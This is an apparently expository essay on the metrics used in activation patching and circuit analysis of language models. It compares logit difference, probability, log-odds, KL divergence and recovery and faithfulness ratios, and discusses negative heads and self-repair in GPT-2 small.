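For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Their main text reports 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these prompts, but an appendix reports it as the average probability of the correct token. The appendix is probably right, because it lists similar figures for two other models (41.1% for GPT-2 large and 50.1% for GPT-J). If so, the 49.0% in the previous section's table is an answer probability and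 is weak evidence of how often the model is right.

The same appendix gives a mean logit difference of 6.85. A margin of that size makes "Paris" more than 900 times as likely as "Kyoto". The model does well on logit difference but only moderately well on probability, because much of the probability goes to tokens that answer neither prompt.

Meng and colleagues had located factual recall in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this by patching five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at every token position. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

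| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token dominates when effects are measured by probability, but by logit difference it matters only slightly more than the middle subject tokens under replacement, and less than them under noise. GPT-J showed the same tendency. Zhang and Nanda don't explain the gap, but it is consistent with the shape of the probability curve. If patches at the last subject token bring the answer close to the top, each logit they add raises its probability more than a logit added at a position where the answer stays improbable. In that case, part of the apparent concentration at one token comes from the metric.

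The location by layer is also less certain than it seemed. With noise, the effect at the last subject token has a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with replacement, where the peak hardly stands out. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper result, by a factor of up to four.

With noise corruption and probability as the metric, patching a window of five MLPs together had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Probability can produce such an excess even when the components' effects on the logits simply add. If two components each add 1 logit to a margin of −3, patching either one raises the probability by 7.2 percentage points, for a sum of 14.4, but patching both raises it by 22.2, which is 1.5 times as much. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% whichever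 metric they used. They suggest that neighbouring layers may do part of the computation jointly, or that a wide patch stops corrupted information from flowing between them.

### Partial effects and changed answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, compared a continuous metric with a discrete one on the indirect-object task. They patched single directions within GPT-2 small's activations, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. A successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. Their continuous metric is the fractional logit difference decrease:

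$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{patched}}}{m}$$

It is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if the patch removes the margin. The discrete metric, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name.

| Patch at the final token | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
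| One direction in the residual stream, found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found from attention gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching the MLP direction has almost no effect on accuracy, but it removes nearly half of the average logit difference of 3.5. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because circuits often have several components that carry the same signal. If their effects add up, two patches of this size would leave a small positive logit difference, and a third would make it negative.

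The comparison also shows how the strength of the behaviour affects accuracy. The MLP direction lowers the margin by about 1.6 logits. The same shift would by itself reverse the average preference on the prompts that repeat the correct name, where the mean margin is 1.23.

A large change in the logit difference doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues present the MLP direction as an illusion. Patching the whole MLP gives a slightly negative FLDD, and patching the single direction works only because it activates a pathway that is dormant on normal prompts. A discrete metric would have hidden this effect, along with equally large effects of real components.

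An average FLDD above 100% does not necessarily mean that the patch reverses the preference more often than not, although Makelov and colleagues write that it does. In their own results, the gradient direction has an FLDD of 111.5% but an interchange accuracy of 45.1%. A minority of prompts with very large values can push the average above 100%, especially since the formula divides by each prompt's own margin. A third token may also outscore both names on some prompts.

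### When the logit difference misleads

A patch can raise the logit difference without restoring any information. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "John" in the clean run and 3.5 lower in the corrupted run. A patch to the corrupted run that destroys all information about the names would leave the two equally likely. The logit difference would rise from −3.5 to 0, halfway to its clean value.

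Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking each answer's logit or log probability. A patch that restores the behaviour should make "Mary" more likely, whereas one that only damages the model mostly makes "John" less likely. The answer's probability and top-1 accuracy don't have this particular weakness, since damage seldom makes the right answer more probable.

Noising has a similar problem in reverse, because damage also moves a positive margin towards zero. A margin well below zero is better evidence, since the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. The strongest S-inhibition patch in the first section gives a margin of −3.16. When the clean margin is only 0.5 logits, a damaged model is harder to distinguish from one that has switched answers, because their margins are much closer together.

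The logit difference also leaves out every token except the two chosen answers. A patch could raise the logit of "the" far above those of both names without changing the difference between them, and the model would then output neither name. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measures both logits and probabilities for this reason. It follows the scores of the answer letters and of the highest-scoring other token from layer to layer, in three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions.

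The extra line was useful when they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X. Some models first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, which weren't among the options, and switched to the right letters only in later layers. A margin between Q and Z would not have revealed this. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that probabilities are easier to compare across models than logits, whose scales often differ, and that they separate a change in the answer letters' scores from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

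#### Probability differences

A compromise is to subtract the two probabilities. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports this probability difference alongside the logit difference for tasks on which other tokens absorb a lot of the probability. A little algebra shows how the two relate:

$$p_r - p_w = (p_r + p_w)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

The probability difference is the total probability of the two answers multiplied by a function of the margin that levels off at 1. In the sentence about the bottle of milk, it is 70% minus 4.5%, or about 65 percentage points. If the two names together had only 1% of the probability, it could not exceed 1 percentage point, however large the margin. It therefore shrinks when a third token takes most of the probability, but like probability itself, it barely changes in response to small effects on an improbable answer.

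For tasks with many correct answers, *Beyond Patching* sums probabilities over sets of tokens, as Hanna and colleagues did for greater-than. Summing logits instead makes the metric depend on how many tokens each set contains. Zhang and Nanda's logit difference for greater-than adds up the logits of all years above the start year and subtracts those of all years below it. If the start year ends in 32, there are 67 years above it and 32 below. A component that raises the logit of every two-digit number by 1 then raises the metric by 35, though it doesn't favour later years. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the same kind of sum for singular and plural verbs, which has this problem whenever the two sets differ in size. Averaging the logits within each set would avoid it.

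Raw logits have an arbitrary zero point. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of models that close parentheses unreliably, measures its circuits' faithfulness by dividing the correct token's logit by the largest logit. By this measure, "John" in the milk sentence would score 15.35/18.09, or 85%, even though "Mary" is about 15 times as likely. Subtracting 10 from every logit would lower the score to 66%, but the logit difference would stay at 2.74 and the model's behaviour would not change.

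### Log-odds

The log-odds of an answer compare it with all other tokens combined:

$$\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r} = z_r - \log\sum_{j\neq r} e^{z_j}$$

With two possible answers, the log-odds of the correct answer equal the logit difference. With a full vocabulary, they measure the correct answer's margin over all other tokens combined, so a third token with a high logit lowers them.

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) uses log-odds because the usual alternatives, probability and log-probability, lose sensitivity at the extremes. When a probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the log-odds rise by 9.22, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. When a probability falls from 1% to 0.00001%, the log-odds and log-probability both fall by about 11.5, but the probability again changes by less than one percentage point.

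They also prove that adding $c$ to an answer's logit, with the other logits fixed, always adds $c$ to its log-odds. This follows from the equation above, because the sum on the right doesn't contain $z_r$.

Log-odds suited the experiment in *Forbidden Facts*, in which Llama-2 had to complete a factual sentence without using a forbidden word. Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average, which often leaves little probability to measure. The paper ranked the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,057 components by their direct effect on the log-odds and found that the top 35 together were enough to produce the full suppression. The separate effects of a few components roughly added up to their joint effect, but for larger groups the sum was smaller than the joint effect.

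However, log-odds don't cancel a boost that both names share. If a head raises "Mary" and "John" equally at the expense of "the", the log-odds of "Mary" go up. The logit difference between the two names is therefore a more specific measure of the choice between them, but log-odds capture more of the failure when a behaviour is weak because some third token usually wins.

Some papers use related names for other quantities. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, measures interventions by a log odds-ratio:

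$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right) = m - m'$$

Here $y_b$ is the original prompt's answer, $y_s$ is the answer to the prompt that supplies the activation, and the primes mark the patched run. The right-hand side is the drop in the logit difference. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) modifies the formula to follow one token across both prompts. The modified score is the token's loss of log probability when patching in one direction plus its gain when patching in the other. This score responds to changes in any competing token, and the effect of a component that raises both answers' logits no longer cancels within each run.

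### KL divergence

KL divergence is useful when a researcher wants a circuit to reproduce the model's full behaviour on a prompt. A circuit that omits the components that lower the right answer's logit can have a larger margin than the full model, which makes it look better than a complete circuit. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also tracks variation unrelated to the task. About half of GPT-2 small's probability on indirect-object prompts goes to words other than the two names, and a patch that shifts probability among those words changes the divergence without affecting the choice of name.

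Very small divergences are also hard to compute. If a patch changes one token's logit by a small amount $c$, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,c^2$$

where $p$ is that token's probability. Because of the square, halving the change in the logit quarters the score. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes matters worse for improbable answers. A shift of 0.01 logits in a token with a probability of 0.1% gives a divergence of about $5\times10^{-8}$, roughly the size of the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

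Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how often PyTorch, the software library behind much of this research, computes KL divergence incorrectly. The standard formulas add terms that nearly cancel when two distributions are close, so the rounding errors can exceed the true value. Some of the wrong values are negative, which a true KL divergence can never be, but many are positive and look normal. In circuit analysis of GPT-2 models, such errors affected 19% to 59% of the scores given to individual connections. More accurate formulas removed nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues also had numerical problems with KL divergence when they searched for circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models.

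These errors are mainly in connections with tiny effects, so they may not change the top of a ranking. They matter more when a behaviour is so weak that the effects of interest are also tiny, or when a researcher keeps thousands of connections and the order near the cutoff determines which ones are included in the circuit.

### Accuracy in confirmatory tests

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra computation compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics give conflicting results. But they distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for important components, from confirmatory patching, which tests a finished hypothesis by patching many components at once. In exploratory work, if ten components each contribute modestly, accuracy can make all of them look irrelevant, or make whichever one crosses the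 threshold look solely responsible. Accuracy is better suited to a confirmatory test, where the researcher expects something close to a yes or no and usually wants to explain whether the model gets the answer right.

Comparing accuracy can also show that a circuit fails to match the model even when their mean margins are equal. On prompts that repeat the correct name, GPT-2 small has a mean margin of 1.23, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, and chooses the right name 77% of the time. A circuit with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 would choose it about 99% of the time. It would be a poor account of this behaviour, whose main feature is its unreliability.

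*S^3martCirc* (2026), a method for finding circuits, reports a circuit's loss of accuracy and the change in the logit of the full model's predicted answer. Using the model's own prediction makes sense for a model that is often wrong, because the circuit should reproduce that prediction whether or not it is correct.

When the model's margin is small, though, even a confirmatory accuracy score needs careful interpretation. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is half a logit below the model's on every prompt. On ordinary indirect-object prompts, this would reduce pairwise accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, from 99% to 98%. On the prompts that repeat the correct name, it would reduce accuracy by about 10 points, from 77% to 67%. The circuit would look much worse on those prompts, although its error in logits is the same.

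## Recovery scores when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ

A patch that adds 0.35 logits to the margin could account for a small part of a behaviour or nearly all of it. To tell which, researchers often divide the patching effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The result is the recovery score:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

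Here $m$ is the logit difference, and the clean prompt's answer counts as correct in all three runs. The score is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it restores the clean run's logit difference. For noising, the numerator becomes $m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}$ and the denominator stays the same.

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is large on the indirect-object task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) measured a clean margin of 3.55 in GPT-2 small. The margin fell to −3.55, a gap of 7.1, when they replaced every head's output with its output on a prompt with the subject's name swapped. A shift of 0.35 logits is a recovery of 5% when the gap is 7, but 87.5% when the gap is 0.4.

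The gap between the clean and corrupted margins can be small because the model barely prefers the right answer on the clean prompt, or because the corruption leaves much of that preference intact. The type of corruption affects the gap even for a strong behaviour. If the corrupted prompt has a third name as the giver, neither original name has a systematic advantage, so the corrupted margin should average about zero and the gap about 3.55.

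For a single pair of prompts, dividing by the gap scales every head's effect equally, so it keeps the ranking of heads but changes which ones pass a fixed threshold. If a researcher counts every head with a recovery above 10%, a head's effect must exceed 0.7 logits when the gap is 7, but only 0.04 when the gap is 0.4.

### Measurement error

The three margins in the formula are usually averages over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give slightly different averages. If each average has an independent standard error of $\sigma$ and the gap is $G$, the standard error of the recovery score is approximately

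$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{1 + R^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

For scores between 0% and 100%, the square root is between 1.2 and 1.42, so the error depends mainly on $\sigma/G$. The table shows the result for a patching effect of 0.35 logits and a $\sigma$ of 0.1.

| Gap (logits) | Recovery score | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 2 |
| 3.5 | 10% | 4 |
| 1 | 35% | 12 |
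| 0.4 | 87.5% | 33 |

In practice the errors are not independent, because all three runs use matched prompts. The errors may partly cancel, and if they do, the formula overstates the error.

The formula is also unreliable when the gap is not much larger than its standard error. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.14, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.68. An effect of 0.35 logits would be a recovery of about 290% if the gap were 0.12 and 51% if it were 0.68, and a symmetric error bar would hide how lopsided that range is.

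### Gaps with the wrong sign

Sometimes a model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one. The denominator of the recovery score is then negative, so a patch that makes the answer worse gets a positive score.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, came across this problem when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. Their metric was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. In place of the patched run, they used the circuit's output with everything else corrupted. (Their scores differ slightly from what the rounded values in the table would give.)

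| Question | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Recovery score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% | 0% |

On question 2, the model did better on the corrupted version than on the clean one. The circuit did worse than the model on either version, but it scores 132% because the numerator and denominator are both negative. On question 1, the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.12, so a circuit that differs from the model by 0.14 appears to recover more than twice the behaviour.

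The last column is the replacement that Wu and Barez propose, normalised deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - R|,\ 1)$$

This score always lies between 0% and 100%, so a few extreme prompts can no longer dominate an average. It drops by the same amount whether a circuit overshoots the model's value or undershoots it by the same distance. However, the score still depends on the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The circuit for question 1 misses the model's value by 0.14 and the circuit for question 3 misses it by 1.09, yet both score 0%.

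### Averaging over prompts

A researcher with many prompts can either calculate a recovery score for each one and average the scores, or average the effects and the gaps first and then divide. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a patch has effects of 0.4 and 0.3 logits on two prompts with gaps of 4.0 and 0.1 logits. The separate scores are 10% and 300%, which average to 155%. Averaging first gives 0.35/2.05, or about 17%.

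The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the separate scores, with each prompt weighted by its gap:

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i G_i} = \sum_i \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}\,R_i$$

$E_i$ is the patching effect on prompt $i$. In the example, the prompt with the larger gap has 98% of the weight. The mean of ratios gives both prompts equal weight, even though the score for the prompt with the tiny gap is far more sensitive to error.

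The choice can also reverse the ranking of two heads. If another head has effects of 1.2 and 0.1 logits on the same prompts, its mean of ratios is 65% and its ratio of means is 32%. It ranks below the original head by the mean of ratios but above it by the ratio of means.

The mean of ratios is a reasonable choice if the researcher wants to know how much a patch recovers on a typical prompt and every gap is well above zero. For a weak behaviour, some gaps will usually be close to zero or negative, so the ratio of means is safer because it only requires the average gap to be large compared with its error.

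Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the two averages on the indirect-object circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had used the ratio of means to get their figure of 87%. The mean of ratios was substantially higher, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Among 1,000 prompts that otherwise average 100%, one prompt at 10,000% raises the mean by about 10 percentage points.

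Such outliers could affect which circuit a search finds. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, defines faithfulness as a mean of per-prompt ratios. Its search starts with the 100 highest-scoring connections and adds 20 at a time until the mean is between 99% and 101%. If the model's margin is large on every prompt, the mean of ratios should behave much like a ratio of means. But if a few margins are close to zero, one prompt could determine where the search stops. A mean of 100% could also come from one prompt at 300% and another at −100%.

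### Faithfulness as a ratio

Faithfulness scores for circuits have the same problems. Wang and colleagues originally defined faithfulness as a difference in logits, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the full model's average margin and $F(C)$ is the circuit's. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, a shortfall of 13%, which gives the figure of 87%.

Later papers often report one of two ratios:

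$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

$F(\varnothing)$ is the margin with every component ablated. When the ablation uses corrupted activations, the ratio on the right is the recovery score with the circuit in place of the patch. Subtracting $F(\varnothing)$ removes anything that is the same in every run, such as a fixed bias towards "John". The ratio on the left includes that bias in the circuit's score.

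O'Neill and Bui published the margins behind their scores, so it is possible to compare the two ratios on the same data.

| Heads left intact | Margin | Simple ratio | Ratio with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.55 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 heads found by O'Neill and Bui | 3.62 | 102% | 101% |
| 26 heads found by Wang and colleagues | 4.11 | 116% | 108% |
| 40 random other heads | −2.23 | −63% | 19% |
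| None | −3.55 | −100% | 0% |

The random heads score −63% by the simple ratio and 19% by the other formula, and both scores are correct. The simple ratio is negative because the circuit's output favours the wrong name. It does so less strongly than the fully corrupted model's output, so the other score is positive.

The model's margin affects the score as much as the formula does. If a circuit's margin is 0.46 logits below the model's margin of 3.56, its simple ratio is 87%. The same shortfall gives 63% when the model's margin is 1.23, as on the prompts that repeat the correct name, and 8% when the model's margin is 0.5.

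Wu and colleagues made a similar argument about individual prompts. They measured unfaithfulness as how far the baseline ratio was from 1, and found that the worst scores tend to occur where the model's behaviour is weakest. They concluded that most of the variation is benign and not caused by defects in the circuits. This is reassuring if the behaviour is strong and only a few prompts are awkward. But if the behaviour is weak on most prompts, a score that is unreliable at small margins provides little evidence for or against the circuit.

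### Scores above 100% and below zero

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit scored 0.46 logits below the full model in their own test but 0.56 logits above it in O'Neill and Bui's. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the other heads, while O'Neill and Bui replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where the subject's name was swapped. Whether a circuit recovers more or less than 100% of the model's score therefore depends partly on the test.

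O'Neill and Bui describe their circuit's margin of 3.62 logits, which is 0.07 above the full model's, as an improvement. It may be one if the aim is to perform the task. But a circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does, so the excess is a very small error, just as an equal shortfall would be.

A recovery score above 100% can have several causes, and the ratio alone doesn't show which one applies. The circuit may leave out heads that lower the correct answer's score, the replacement activations may push the margin up, or the denominator may be too small or have the wrong sign.

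A score below zero is also ambiguous. With the simple ratio, it means the circuit and the model prefer different answers on average. With a baseline, it means the circuit is on the same side of the clean value as the corrupted run, but further away. If the gap between the clean and corrupted runs has the wrong sign, a circuit can score below zero even though it does better than the corrupted run.

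A score close to 100% doesn't prove that a circuit is complete either. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the heads that lower the correct answer's logit and the heads that replace missing name movers. Its margin was within 0.1 logits of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. The omission showed only when they removed further heads from both the simpler circuit and the model. The model then kept much more of its margin than the circuit did.

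### How ablation choices change faithfulness

Miller and colleagues listed six choices that researchers make when testing a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, what to replace their activations with, which token positions to ablate, whether to remove clean activations or restore them, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They examined seven well-known studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

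They then varied some of these choices for the indirect-object circuit:

- Ablating individual connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads.
- Replacing activations with values from a single corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every token position, rather than only at specific ones, gave lower scores.
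- For mean ablation, scores rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average.

Wang and colleagues' original test gave 87%, but some of the alternatives gave scores above 100% or below zero. Miller and colleagues were particularly concerned about the test that ablates connections at specific positions, because it matches the hypothesis most closely. Its median score was well over 100%.

The ablation also determines what counts as no performance. In another of their tests, a 2.8-billion-parameter model chose which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Replacing its activations with those from a corrupted prompt gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always featured an athlete from a different sport and the model named that athlete's sport instead. An accuracy of 33% would therefore be no recovery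 by the mean-ablation baseline, but a third of the way to perfect accuracy by the corrupted-prompt baseline.

Miller and colleagues also tested tiny models that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It needs a connection that carries each token's position to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that connection's activations with those from another prompt does no harm and makes the connection seem unnecessary. It seems essential if the activations are set to zero instead, because that destroys the position information. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried could recover the circuit perfectly.

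They conclude that a task isn't fully defined until the researcher has chosen an ablation. For indirect objects, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle every choice, and the unsettled choices matter more when the margin is small. If two reasonable ablations give margins that differ by 0.5 logits, the simple ratio changes by 14 percentage points for a model with a margin of 3.56 and by 100 points for one with a margin of 0.5.

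### Soft and hard faithfulness

A score that doesn't involve division avoids the problem of a small denominator. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that scores connections separately at each token position, and evaluated its circuits in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the simple ratio of the circuit's metric to the model's. Hard faithfulness is 1 if the circuit and the model predict the same token at the end of the prompt, and 0 otherwise. Haklay and colleagues prefer hard faithfulness because it is closer to the model's behaviour.

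The table shows the two scores for a circuit whose margin is always 0.5 logits below the model's, assuming one of the two names is always the top prediction.

| Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Soft faithfulness | Hard faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 87.5% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 17% | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −67% | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.7 | 350% | 1 |

Hard faithfulness never takes extreme values, so its average over prompts is easy to interpret. But like accuracy, it doesn't reflect the circuit's error when the model's margin is large, and small errors can change it when the margin is close to zero. It also has a chance level, since a circuit that picked one of the two names at random would agree with the model half the time.

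The choice of prompts affects both scores. For the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of prompts correctly when the indirect object came first in the sentence and 87.1% when it came second. The filter removes prompts with negative margins but keeps those with very small positive ones, so soft faithfulness can still be unstable on individual prompts. Hard faithfulness on the filtered prompts equals the circuit's accuracy, because the model answers all of them correctly.

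The agreement score in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* is similar, but it compares only a fixed set of candidate answers. A circuit can therefore match the model on the names even when its top token is "the".

### What to report

A study that reports a recovery or faithfulness score should print the clean, corrupted and patched values beside it, because readers can't work them out from the ratio. It should also state the ablation and the method of averaging. O'Neill and Bui's table is a good example, because it shows that a score of 108% stands for a margin of 4.11 against 3.55.

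Researchers should also set a minimum gap before they see the results, and report only raw effects when the gap is smaller. Setting it afterwards would let them choose the cutoff that gives the most convincing score. Under the error formula, the gap needs to be at least about 14 times the standard error of each margin to keep the standard error of a score below 10 percentage points. If each margin has a standard error of 0.1 logits, the minimum gap is about 1.4 logits.

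Applying the minimum to the average gap is better than applying it to individual prompts, because the prompts left after filtering would no longer represent the weak behaviour under study. For example, if margins follow the normal distributions estimated earlier, a researcher who uses the simple ratio and drops every prompt on which the model's margin is below 1 logit would remove about 3% of ordinary indirect-object prompts but 45% of those that repeat the correct name.

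### Comparing tasks and models

The main argument for ratios is that raw effects are hard to compare. Tasks use different metrics, and some models have larger logit differences than others, so an effect of 0.35 logits may be important in one model and minor in another. Wu and Barez report that, on average, circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question. Averaging over such different questions requires a common scale.

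This is a good reason to calculate ratios, but not all ratios are comparable. The two scores need similar ablations and baselines, which the seven studies that Miller and colleagues examined did not use. The gaps between the clean and corrupted runs also need to be large enough. Wu and Barez note that recovery scores for circuits usually stay between 0% and 100% on simple tasks such as identifying indirect objects, but often fall outside that range on MMLU. The ratio is therefore least reliable when comparing a strong behaviour with a weak one.

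Logit differences are also more comparable than this argument suggests. In any model, adding 0.35 to the logit difference multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.4. If a head adds 0.35 on two tasks where the clean and corrupted runs differ by 7 and 0.4, its recovery scores are 5% and 87.5%. The head supplies a larger share of the weaker behaviour, but its effect on the odds is the same in both tasks.

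## Components that lower the correct answer or replace one another

A small margin can come from components with large effects that mostly cancel. Suppose some heads add 3.0 logits to the margin and others subtract 2.6, leaving 0.4. If the heads act independently, removing the helpful ones takes the margin to −2.6, and removing the harmful ones takes it to 3.0. The margin changes by 7.5 times its original size in the first case and 6.5 times in the second.

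A margin of this kind is also fragile. If the helpful heads contribute 15% less on another prompt, they add 2.55 logits, the margin becomes −0.05, and the model ranks the wrong answer higher. If a single head supplied the whole 0.4, the same reduction would leave 0.34. Two models with the same small margin on one prompt can therefore differ a lot in consistency across prompts.

Cancellation also makes circuits harder to judge. A circuit that contained none of the harmful heads, and only heads that supply 0.4 of the 3.0 logits, could match the model's margin exactly while leaving out 87% of the positive contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of difficulty an unsolved problem.

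### Negative heads in GPT-2 small

Even on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small gives the correct name a large margin over the other name, some heads raise that margin and others lower it. Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching from each head directly to the logits, using replacement activations from sentences containing three random names. Patching the name movers lowered the margin sharply, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it sharply, so these two heads reduce the margin in an ordinary run.

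These negative heads attend to names much like the name movers, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test from the first section after reversing the sign of each head's output. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time for the negative heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads help the model avoid high loss on its mistakes by hedging its predictions. The training loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model lowers the probability of its top token from 99% to 90% and shares the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the top token is correct, the loss rises by about 0.1. If another token is correct, that token is now ten times as probable, so the loss falls by about 2.3.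 Hedging therefore lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Earlier layers may predict that a token from the context will appear again. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love". Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In a sample from the 5% of completions on which the head had the largest effect, 80% fitted this description.

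They also looked for the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. For 95.72% of tokens, the head's attention weights match a prediction of the token most strongly to the same token in the context. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained, as measured by KL divergence. The description isn't precise about when the head acts or how strongly, but it covers far more than one task.

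Hedging and copy suppression are compatible, because copy suppression describes what the head does and hedging is a possible reason training produced that behaviour. Removing the head's direct contribution turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which is some evidence for hedging. But McDougall and colleagues point out that better calibration could be a side effect. The head might have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

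On the indirect-object task, the name that the name movers copy happens to be the right answer, so suppressing it hurts performance. A small margin on another copying task could have the same cause. The model might identify the right token before a general mechanism lowers that token's score.

### Self-repair

The opening example assumed that heads act independently, but head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it. If the harmful heads' −2.6 logits are entirely a response to the helpful heads' 3.0, removing the helpful heads removes both contributions, and the margin falls from 0.4 to zero. Ablation therefore gives an effect of 0.4 logits for heads that directly contribute 3.0.

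Researchers call this self-repair: later components change their output in a way that makes up for the loss of an earlier one. If a component contributes $X$ logits directly and later components change their contributions by $R$ when it is gone, the margin changes by

$$\Delta m = -X + R$$

The later components can supply $R$ by opposing the answer less or by supporting it more. Wang and colleagues saw both when they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The margin fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits. The negative heads lowered the margin less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. Other heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", and four of the eight closely resemble the original name movers.

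McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. When the name movers promote "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend less to it and so copy it less. Removing the name movers stops both reactions, and each change raises the margin.

Self-repair doesn't always help the model answer correctly. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the prediction it would have suppressed is still present at head 11.10, which often suppresses it instead. Ablating one negative head can therefore understate its effect, just as ablating one name mover can.

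### How much of an effect remains visible

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Self-repair was strongest when they replaced a middle layer, and later attention layers and MLPs then together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads were caused by dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout, so self-repair evidently doesn't require it.

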